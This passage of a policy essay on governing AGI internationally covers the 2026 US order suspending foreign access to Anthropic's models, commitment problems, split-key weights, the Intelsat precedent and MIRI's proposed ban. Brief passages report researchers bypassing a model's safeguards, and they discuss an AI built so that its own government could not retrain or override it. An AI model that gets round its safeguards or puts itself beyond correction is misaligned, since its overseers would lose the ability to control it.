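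An abstention treaty could expire after a few years unless the outside states chose to renew it, much as many courts will enforce a paid agreement not to compete with a former employer for a year or two, but not for life. Renewal would let those states ask for more if AGI turned out to be worth more than they had thought. They could also insist on a vote on the compute limit. India's 0.9% would then look more like one term of an ordinary treaty and less like something India was given to stay silent.

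## Could outside states rely on the promises made to them?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two newest AI models. The order lasted eighteen days and broke no treaty, because nobody had promised foreign users permanent access. But it showed other governments what it is like to depend on a supplier that must follow US orders. A promise from a centralized AGI project would be harder to rely on, because the founders might no longer need anyone else's help when they had to keep it.

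### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore offered the first version only to selected organisations, which used it to repair their systems under Project Glasswing. On 2 June it extended the offer to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, in fields such as power and healthcare, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The countries included India, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, The Free Press Journal reported.

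On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. The US government's letter arrived on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

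It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But on 12 June, a foreign government had no information with which to judge the danger for itself.

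On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

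### Brussels, Paris and New Delhi

The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Both objected to Washington including its allies in the restriction, but neither denied that a government may restrict a dangerous model.

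President Emmanuel Macron of France was hosting the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, that week. He approved of American officials taking the danger seriously but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reported that he also appealed to American self-interest, arguing that customers wouldn't buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. As insurance, he promised more money for French AI companies.

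The G7 discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. This would probably help France and Japan, but it would do nothing for a country that Washington didn't trust or hadn't considered. Chatham House expected the scheme to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, asked the United States to assure India of reliable access to AI technology. He raised the matter in Washington on 25 June during a summit of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain pact. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, quoted him as saying the Americans replied that access to technology, once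 provided, "will not be cut off". He told ANI they said only that access would not be an issue "for trusted partners".

India can't rely much on the American assurance. It is one official's account of a conversation, and a court would probably treat it as a political pledge, as the International Court of Justice did with Nicaragua's promise of elections. Washington would decide whether India was still trusted. The assurance also covers only access that India already has. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that by late September Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, only to American organisations. This left India without the newest model but did not break the assurance.

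Britain fared little better, although it is one of America's closest intelligence partners and would be a founder of the "Intelsat for AGI". In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities, until the US government had tested them first. An official said this was "because they're American companies". The administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The rules behind such decisions were still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as one of the unknowns whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

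The June cut-off was a mild test of dependence. Fable had been on sale for three days, so hardly any hospital or ministry could have come to rely on it. Anyone who lost it could go back to an older Anthropic model or switch to OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer. Under an AGI monopoly, countries that lost access would have no comparable product to switch to, and they might have spent ten years reorganising their economies around it.

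The cut-off was also short. Anthropic wanted its customers back, allies were complaining, and the administration was trying to sell American AI abroad. Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls that President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Obama's administration later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but European judges have since struck down two transatlantic data agreements. A reputation for unreliability can therefore do damage for years, which gives Washington a reason to keep its word as long as it needs foreign customers.

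### A promise that falls due after AGI

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a government makes a promise while it needs something but has to keep the promise after the need has passed. Today the United States needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese chips and foreign buyers, and the founders of an AGI project would also need other countries to hold back. Later, AGI might design the chips and run the factories. A Forethought newsletter post on how middle powers might protect themselves describes a scenario in which the United States produces 99% of the world's output. In that scenario, threatening to stop selling chip-making machines would give the Netherlands very little leverage.

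In a separate note on AGI and world government, Forethought suggests that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government if progress were fast enough. It concludes that countries outside the project should get "credible reassurances around their sovereignty". A treaty could easily include such reassurances, but they would be hard to make credible because no outside party could enforce a treaty against a world government.

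Outside states can rely more on promises that are kept before AGI exists. If the founders train Ghanaian engineers or pay for a power station by then, they can't easily take either back. Access to models, a share of the profits and respect for borders all fall due later, as does most of what the Intelsat plan offers outside states. After 1994, Ukraine received the reactor fuel it was promised, but the promise about its borders was broken, which suggests that a government should get as much as possible in advance.

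The founders might still keep their promises. Serving Ghana's API requests would cost an AGI-powered economy almost nothing, and voters and officials often want their country to honour its agreements. But if Ghana has become unimportant to the founders, they would lose almost nothing by breaking the promise. A president with a grievance, or an official who wanted the computing time for something else, would be enough to end the arrangement.

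### When would it make sense to sign?

A government weighing an offer could write the decision as an inequality. It should sign if

qB + (1 − q)L ≥ F

Here q is the chance that the founders keep their promise, B is how well the country does if they keep it, L is how well it does if they break it, and F is how well it does if it refuses to sign. The left side is the average result of signing. As long as B is larger than L, the inequality can be rearranged to give the lowest chance of a kept promise that the country should accept:

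q ≥ (F − L) / (B − L)

In the invented examples below, 100 is the country's position today.

| Situation | B | L | F | Lowest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good alternative, generous offer | 200 | 60 | 130 | 50% |
| Poor alternative, generous offer | 200 | 60 | 70 | 7% |
| Poor alternative, generous offer, heavy dependence | 200 | 40 | 70 | 19% |
| Poor alternative, bad offer | 90 | 60 | 70 | 33% |
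| Bad offer, but trade continues after a refusal | 90 | 60 | 95 | None |

If India could join a rival project, it might want at least an even chance that the founders would keep their promise before it signed. A country like Ghana, which would lose its AI-related trade by refusing, should sign even if it thought that chance was only 10%. Betrayal would do more harm if the same country had become dependent on the founders, so the minimum chance it should require would rise from 7% to 19%.

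The bad offer would leave the country worse off than it is today even if the founders kept every promise. If there is an even chance that they will, signing brings an average of 75, a quarter less than the country has now. The country still signs, because refusing would bring 70. If it could refuse and go on trading, it would have 95 and would turn the offer down however trustworthy the founders were. The country signs because of the trade penalty, which does not improve the offer, so its signature is no more proof that the offer is fair than a ransom payment is proof that the ransom was fair.

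The founders could object that an agreement shouldn't be judged against a country's position today, because AGI will disrupt every economy no matter who builds it. If a country was going to fall to 70 anyway, an agreement worth 75 helps it. This objection is fair if ordinary competition would cause the fall, but not if the founders' own trade ban would. Whether an agreement is fair therefore depends partly on why refusing is so bad, and we can't tell that from the fact that a country signed.

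If refusing is as bad as being betrayed, so that F equals L, the country should sign at any value of q above zero. Ghana might be close to this position, because it has no large AI programme to give up. The founders would then not need to make their promises to Ghana believable, since it would sign regardless. They would have to work harder to convince India, so the countries with the least power could easily end up with the weakest guarantees.

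The calculation is harder over long periods because a promise with a 95% chance of surviving each year has only a 36% chance of surviving for twenty. F also depends on what other countries do. India and Brazil might each do well by refusing to sign if they could build something together. But the founders could offer India good terms to sign first, which would leave Brazil without a partner, and then offer Brazil poor terms.

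No government could measure q, and the inequality treats an even chance of 200 or 60 as equal to a certain 130, although a poor country would usually prefer the certain 130. The inequality also leaves out Pettit's objection to living at another state's mercy, which would remain even if q were 100%.

### Kill switches and split keys

Safeguards could make a promise more likely to hold or a betrayal less harmful. Under Forethought's Intelsat plan, the founding members' leaders would share shutdown switches in case the United States seized the data centres after creating AGI. The newsletter post on middle powers describes a cruder safeguard, in which allies could destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. It also mentions putting the centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

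A threat to shut down the data centres is believable only as a response to an extreme betrayal. If Japan's hospitals ran on the project's models, a shutdown would disable their software too. Japan might do it if it had already lost access, but would be unlikely to do it because the United States had raised prices by 10% or kept the newest model to itself for six months. The switches would also be useless if the United States had copied the model to a data centre that the other founders didn't know about. And if each leader could act alone, any one of nine governments could threaten to halt the world's most important computers over an unrelated dispute. Requiring several leaders to agree would reduce this risk but weaken the threat.

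Ghana wouldn't have a switch. It would have to hope that Japan would stop its own hospitals' software on Ghana's behalf.

The plan's other technical safeguard requires six of the nine founders to agree before anyone can unlock a finished model. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and give each founder a part. Cryptographers already know how to divide a key so that any six holders can rebuild it but five learn nothing. With today's practical methods, however, a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy it then. MacAskill includes the safeguard only "if technically feasible". The safeguard also can't stop engineers who know how they made the first model from making another.

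Split weights are meant to stop one founder from taking the model, but the founders can still withdraw it from Ghana, because closing an account doesn't require a key. Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes have a third party hold the code and release it if the supplier fails to meet its obligations. The founders could similarly keep a copy of the model in a sealed data centre in Accra, and independent judges would release the key if access stopped without good reason. They would probably refuse to do this with their most dangerous model, but they would have much less reason to refuse with a two-year-old model, which would still keep the hospitals running.

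### An AI that refuses to conquer

The newsletter post's most ambitious safeguard would be built into the AI itself. Middle powers would demand that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task) be designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, and would give up only the ability to conquer countries that, on an optimistic view, it doesn't want to conquer. In return, those countries would have less reason to sabotage its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

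If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem, because the promise would no longer depend on who was president. But the post itself raises severe objections. For the restriction to bind, the US government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it with a stronger one, or send soldiers to destroy the computers. In practice, the US would have to permanently hand military and political power to a machine, which Americans might reasonably think insane. Other countries would also have to check that this had happened. Inspecting the training wouldn't be enough, because they would also need to know who would win if the government turned against its own AI.

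Present models fall far short of this standard. Anthropic said in its June statement that perfect resistance to "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, did not appear possible for any developer. A government that owned the computers and the weights would have far more effective ways around those safeguards than jailbreaks.

Even a perfectly obedient model would need a definition of interference. An invasion would clearly count, but cutting off AI-related trade might be either lawful pressure or coercion. The designers would have to decide, and under the Intelsat plan the founders would vote on the values built into the model. A stronger version of the proposal would have the AI ensure that other countries kept equal access. Outside states would then depend less on Washington and more on the model being designed correctly.

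The post suggests that, as smaller steps in the meantime, governments could demand to see the written rules for the behaviour of powerful AI used by the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. These steps would be worth taking even if they bound nobody permanently, because a public change to the rules is easier to object to than a secret one.

### Leverage, while it lasts

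Chip-making countries could also press the project to keep its promises by threatening to stop supplying it or to sell to China instead. Forethought's plan gives them seats because of this leverage. The threat is strongest before AGI, when a year's delay could decide the race. It would weaken if American factories could make the same parts, which AGI might help them do.

Allies can gain some leverage over companies too. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks middle powers should make agreements with AI developers instead of with Washington. They would quickly build data centres for American companies to use, and in return would get any model on sale in the United States. The companies would then lobby against a cut-off to protect their investment. That lobbying might not prevent one. In June 2026, Anthropic disputed the order in public and worked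 to have it lifted, but it obeyed the same evening.

In a scenario the newsletter post calls optimistic, the founders always need other countries, because AI creates value by working with factories, physical labour, skilled experts and established businesses, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies competed on price, countries with access might keep a large part of the gains, and the United States would continue to profit from trade with them. This scenario would fail if one project set the price or if robots replaced the factories and workers. It offers a country like Ghana more than chip leverage does, because Ghana's main exports include gold and cocoa, which AGI can't make out of nothing.

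### How the United States lost its majority in Intelsat

The original Intelsat, the satellite consortium, is the best evidence that a dominant state will keep a promise to share control later. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the US vote, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, which Canada, Australia and Japan could together provide. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had established, managed the satellites.

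The interim agreements required the United States to convene talks on permanent ones and gave every party the right to take part in setting policy. The talks opened in February 1969, the year the satellites achieved global coverage. When they stalled, Japan and Australia offered a compromise, and in May 1971 the delegates agreed on a text, which took effect in February 1973. The new agreements capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT by 1979, created an assembly with one vote per country, and set out a procedure for creating separate regional systems.

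American negotiators had expected to lose ground and accepted this in exchange for a quick start. They gave up that ground after the technology had worked, which matters for the commitment problem because the United States by then had the satellites, the rockets and a near-monopoly. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, didn't launch until 1971 and stayed small.

But the United States had reasons to be generous. It had joined with other countries largely to win support in the Cold War, especially in the developing world, and it needed ground stations on foreign soil. AGI might help its owner build better AGI so quickly that nobody could ever catch up, which a satellite network did not do, and its owner might not need anything comparable to foreign ground stations.

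Intelsat's later history is less encouraging for poor countries. Competition had forced it to lower its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination gave poor countries the same low prices. But by the 1990s the Cold War was over and rich countries had fibre-optic cables, so Intelsat's strongest members no longer needed the old arrangement. It ended after 37 years, when Intelsat became a private company in 2001, largely because those members had stopped supporting it.

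Forethought's interim AGI treaty doesn't say who must take part in the talks on a permanent treaty. Intelsat's 1964 agreement did, and that provision helped its smaller members most. Outside states could ask for the same wording, which required talks and gave every party the right to take part. They would do still better if the interim treaty itself included the lower American share, to take effect automatically if the talks failed.

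### Patrons, partners and downloads

An outside state could give up on guarantees, support one superpower and hope that it wins. Some writers on the AI race call this the "Vassal's Wager". The state would give up little at first, and countries such as Japan have done well for decades under American protection. But the patron would have to build AGI first, keep it under control and avoid a ruinous war with its rival. If each of these had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all three would be 34%. Even if all three happened, the state would have only what its patron chose to give it.

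The newsletter post proposes turning the wager into a bargain, in which middle powers would help the United States against China but be ready to change sides if Washington denied them adequate access. The author admits that few politicians would consider this today. The plan also requires China to be a believable alternative, and a country that carried out the threat would exchange one powerful supplier for another.

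A pooled frontier project would let states avoid relying on either patron. Leicht estimated in 2026 that a group of rich democracies, ideally the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, could build a competitive model for about $500 billion over four years, or about 0.4% of their combined output each year. He thinks each six months of delay would add $100 billion. He regards a pooled project as the only strategy that doesn't depend on the Americans making a mistake or the gap closing by itself. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich has similarly called for an "Airbus moment" for AI, according to The Decoder.

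Leicht still thinks it probably won't happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a venture with no clear way to earn the money back. The venture would need perhaps three million advanced American chips and, at first, American coding tools. Washington could withhold both or retaliate over trade or defence. Other experts doubt it would succeed even with the money. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told German journalists that Europe couldn't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts and credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping, an AI researcher in Tübingen, pointed to the shortage of large data centres and electricity.

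The pooled project would be useful even if it never caught up, because a country with a half-built alternative can refuse a bad offer. Members would gain this leverage only if they started the project before promising to abstain. It would also create another club of rich countries. Ghana would gain a useful second Western supplier, but no say in what either supplier built.

Smaller national projects are more common. Around 46 countries are publicly funding about 135 of them, according to Kerry. Few of these projects could produce a frontier model, but they may train people who can adapt one.

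Open-weight models are the easiest protection for most outside states to get, because nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded copy, but the copy won't improve by itself. Leicht put the best open models about four months behind the frontier and expected the gap to grow as leading companies restricted access to their newest systems, which others study and imitate. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing their models. An effective Intelsat treaty would worsen the problem, because developers outside the project couldn't train anything above the compute limit without permission. Countries would be left with old models that could manage a clinic's records but perhaps not defend its computers against a newer model.

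The right mixture depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie paper, sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Fast progress and a large gap produce "Chokepoint World", in which one company or a small group has systems that nobody can easily copy, and Washington has the means and the motive to restrict them. Slower progress with a large gap would presumably produce "Tiered Access". If the gap is small, countries would have less to fear from a cut-off and more to gain from using AI well. The names of the remaining scenarios, "Adopt for Advantage" and "Transform or Die", suggest that the speed of progress would still matter a great deal.

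A successful centralized project would deliberately create Chokepoint World. Winter-Levy recommends that countries control a part of the supply chain that others can't do without, which would help in almost every scenario and most of all in this one. Winter-Levy's example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew how important they would become. South Korea could follow that advice now, but most African countries would need decades. Where the right choice isn't clear, Winter-Levy advises governments to keep their options open and gather information. Promising not to build AGI goes against this advice, because the country gives up an option before it knows which of the four worlds it will live in.

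## May a state that refuses be made to comply?

A country that wants to keep the option of building superintelligence may face the argument from necessity that sovereignty covers a state's own affairs, and superintelligence that could kill everyone on Earth is not one country's affair. On this argument, no government has a right to build it, so forcing one to stop takes away nothing it was entitled to.

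People in the outside states have as much reason to accept this as anyone, since they would die too. But the argument justifies compulsion only if the danger is real, the country that refuses is able to build superintelligence, milder means have failed, and the government compelling it is not building superintelligence itself.

### When necessity applies

Nobody can measure the danger, but many AI researchers take it seriously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at everything. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would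 probably end in catastrophe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less categorical, but they count losing control of AI among the three great dangers of a race, along with war and defeat by a rival. A 10% chance of killing 8.2 billion people comes to 820 million expected deaths, and few governments would let a neighbour run that risk for economic growth. Although these estimates are judgements, they are high enough to justify restraining whoever is taking the risk.

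Ghana isn't developing AGI, and couldn't if it tried. In a post on countries that stay outside an agreement, MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies worked together, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Threatening Ghana with force would therefore achieve nothing. A country that already has large data centres is a harder case, and there will be more hard cases as the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

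Under their draft agreement, if a country breaks the training limits without permission, the other members will assume, without requiring proof, that it is trying to build superintelligence. The main limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of what Belfield estimated for GPT-4, a 2023 model that threatened nobody's survival. The limit is this low partly because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. That uncertainty is a fair reason to set a cautious limit, but not to treat a Brazilian ministry as a threat to humanity because it trained a Portuguese-language model slightly over the limit. Brazil should be able to rebut that assumption by letting inspectors examine the model.

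Governments have barely tried milder means. The draft lists several that should normally come before force: trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It lets states skip these in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which is a wide exception for a technology that might improve itself within months. Countries can also offer inducements. Under MIRI's proposal, members would get supervised time on the coalition's computers, and rich members would help poor ones with expertise and costs.

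A reluctant country might also accept a less demanding rule. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan for a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would keep developing AI but take perhaps a decade instead of a year. If India would sign that, compulsion would not be the only option left.

### A ban on everyone, or on everyone else

The condition about enforcers matters most to outside states because it separates a universal ban, which would also bind the governments that enforce it, from a monopoly, which would exempt them. India could face the same penalty for training the same model under either, but only under a ban would the enforcers also have given up training such models.

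Suppose, for illustration, that the founders' project and an Indian one each have an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. If both run, the chance is 19%. Shutting down the Indian project would cut it to 10%, and the founders could remove the rest by shutting down their own. They can't plead necessity for stopping India's project while refusing to stop theirs. If their project carried only a 1% risk and India's still carried 10%, their case would be much stronger, because stopping India's would cut the total from about 11% to 1%. But they would need evidence for those figures, as they would if they relied on the legal duty to prevent harm.

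The United States doesn't currently meet the condition. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that America is leading China and everyone else "and will continue to do so". They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which weakens the usual excuse that a rival would build it first.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a global halt with a US national project that seeks unilateral control over AI development everywhere. They rate the national project high on three risks: losing control of AI, war, and a bad regime or set of values becoming permanent. They rate the halt low on the first two and medium on the third. Both work at MIRI and favour the halt they were rating.

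| | MIRI's draft ban | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Who may go beyond it | Nobody, apart from exceptions for uses judged safe | The project, and anyone it permits |
| Who can change the rules | The United States and China, together | Two-thirds of the vote, which the founders hold |
| Penalty for staying out | No AI chips; possibly sanctions; force as a last resort | No AI-related trade |

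As it stands, the Intelsat plan's trade exclusion fails the test of necessity. It would punish India for training above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission while the organisation, with its American majority, trained much larger models.

MacAskill could answer that no ban will last, because better methods will eventually let anyone with a modest data centre build superintelligence, so a careful group should build it first. This is the best argument for a monopoly, and Scher and colleagues accept part of it. They would restrict research as well as computing because they fear that better methods would defeat their limits. They also list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. But the argument supports a project that the whole world can check, and the Intelsat plan has no outside inspectors.

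### Two powers in charge

Members of MIRI's coalition would all accept the same limits. Besides the cap on training, they would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored building. In this respect, the draft provides the one rule for everyone that India asked for in 1967. The ban would also remove much of the complaint about lost income, because no country would have an AGI to rent to the others, and members could keep using existing AI.

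It would be unequal because the United States and China would run it. The two countries would form an Executive Council that set policy, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The staff would have to share everything they learned with the two governments, but not with other members. The two could invite more countries onto the Council, but MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 says it may "perhaps ultimately" consist of only the United States and China.

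They could also amend the agreement by themselves, which even the NPT doesn't let its five nuclear powers do.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that nothing would work without the United States and China, and that a small council can react quickly. This explains why both countries need a veto over the limits, but not why Brazil should need their inspectors' approval when neither country would ever need a Brazilian's, or why other members should have no vote on amendments.

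A ban led by two powers forbids the same things to every member but gives Council members more power over how it is run. The Council could use that power to amend the agreement and exempt its own members. The draft requires only that revisions serve the agreement's purposes, and the Council would judge whether they do. Requiring all members to approve any amendment that favours the Council would prevent it from granting such exemptions alone, without slowing down a response to an emergency.

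Under MIRI's proposed agreement, countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them. Members might also ban imports of AI services from these countries and restrict their supplies of raw materials. Members would forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or publish banned research anywhere in the world. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they move to a country that never signed.

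A member could leave only after giving a year's notice and handing over or disabling its large chip clusters. The other members could still act against it afterwards if it worked on superintelligence.

How a ban would end also matters to outside states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the treaty entirely. Finke recommends a ban for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, founded at the start, would specify when AI development could safely go further. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke wants to protect sovereignty because a government that keeps too little of it is more likely to break the agreement. Ghana might do better to seek a seat in the new organisation than on the Council, because the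 organisation would set the conditions for resuming development.

### Bombing a data centre

If everything else failed, the MIRI draft would allow members to take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military attacks on AI hardware. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to explain itself publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government. The Council would review each case, but it decides by consensus. If the United States bombed a data centre in a country outside the agreement, it would apparently have to agree to any finding that it had acted wrongly.

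Members would agree in advance not to treat such attacks as aggression. A country that never joined would not have agreed to this, and could rely on Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The main exceptions are action that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51. The draft relies on Article 51, but that article allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack.

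Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen. Middle East Eye explains that the state must have clear evidence that the other state intends to attack, and only a short time left to prevent it. A government building superintelligence to cure diseases does not intend to attack. Defenders of force could reply that the superintelligence itself would be the attacker, and that it would be too late to prevent the attack once the superintelligence existed.

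The lawyer Federica D'Alessandra describes a "last window" argument in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, under which the legality of a strike depends on whether Iran was assembling a bomb at the time. By that standard, a government might conceivably justify stopping the final training run of a superintelligence, but not destroying a half-built data centre.

Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but the strikes don't show that the law allows such attacks. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) found them legally unjustified and added that they had cut off inspectors' access, leaving the IAEA unable to account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. When the two countries attacked Iran again in February 2026, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that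 no Iranian attack was imminent "even on the broadest possible understanding". D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, warned that the legal limits were already weakening. Countries that can't defend themselves have the most to lose if those limits fail.

International law has its own plea of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when it faces a grave and imminent peril and has no other way to avert it. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the plea never excuses aggression, and a state that helped cause the peril can't use it. The plea might excuse the founders for breaking a trade treaty with India, but not if their own race to build AGI had created the danger. This second limit resembles the moral condition that the enforcer must not be doing what it forbids others to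 do.

Secret cyber sabotage is less clearly illegal. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that most such operations would not count as a use of force, though other limits on interfering with foreign states would still apply. Bombing data centres raises further problems even in a lawful war, because they also run services that civilians depend on. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considered Iranian attacks on data centres likely war crimes.

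The closest precedent for outside states is Israel's bombing of a nuclear reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981. Israel believed the reactor would help Iraq make a bomb. Twelve days later the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, in which it condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had passed its inspections, while Israel had never joined.

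The resolution also recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of all states, "especially the developing countries", to develop technological and nuclear programmes for peaceful purposes. That wording would strongly support a claim by India or Brazil. But the Council tied the right to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and it imposed no penalty on Israel. The later discovery of Iraq's secret bomb programme made the raid look wiser, though some historians think the raid led Saddam Hussein to expand the programme.

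### What the Security Council could order

The Security Council could lawfully compel a refusing state to comply, although the founders could not. If it finds a threat to the peace, it may impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

In April 2004 the Council used this power to impose non-proliferation duties on every state. The sponsors feared that terrorists would acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons before anyone could negotiate a treaty. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) requires states to secure the relevant materials and control their borders. It also bars them from supporting terrorists or other non-state actors seeking such weapons, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall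 Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004). A similar resolution on AI could oblige Ghana to license its data centres and prosecute anyone who tried to build superintelligence in them, even if Ghana had rejected every AI treaty.

Several governments objected to the method. In the UN Security Council's debate on 22 April, India complained that the Council was taking on the power to make laws, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" India wanted agreements in this field to be negotiated, "not imposed", and said that export controls had often denied technology to responsible countries. Peru wanted states to make such rules by treaty, on an equal footing. South Africa worried about hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics that handle materials with more than one use, a worry that would be much greater if the controls covered computers. According to RFE/RL, Pakistan's ambassador, Munir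 Akram, said that a body in which five nuclear-armed states held vetoes was not the most appropriate one to oversee non-proliferation.

Singapore gave the best answer. It agreed that a treaty would be ideal, but said negotiations could take years and "time is not on our side". People who expect superintelligence soon would make the same argument. New Zealand accepted the urgency but called the resolution a stopgap and wanted work on treaties to start at once. Temporary Council orders would suit AI too if states began negotiating a treaty at the same time, especially if the orders expired on a fixed date.

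The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously after the sponsors revised the text three times. Pakistan voted in favour but repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the Council's record. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, nevertheless describes the resolution as "international legislation".

The resolution is aimed at terrorists and smugglers, not at governments' own programmes, and the American delegate told the April debate that it was "not about enforcement". But the Council has also imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea over their nuclear programmes, and it could do the same to India over superintelligence if no permanent member vetoed the move. The United States would veto any action against itself, and the other four permanent members could do the same. Britain and the United States are both founders in the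 Intelsat plan, so either could veto action against the monopoly. The clearest legal means of forcing a state to comply therefore can't be used against the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

### Could outside states stop the leader?

The necessity argument applies to powerful countries too. If an American project might kill everyone, India has as much right to stop it as the United States would have to stop an Indian one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that governments already have an international duty to regulate AI, partly because they must protect the right to life. Such a duty would fall most heavily on the governments whose companies were closest to superintelligence.

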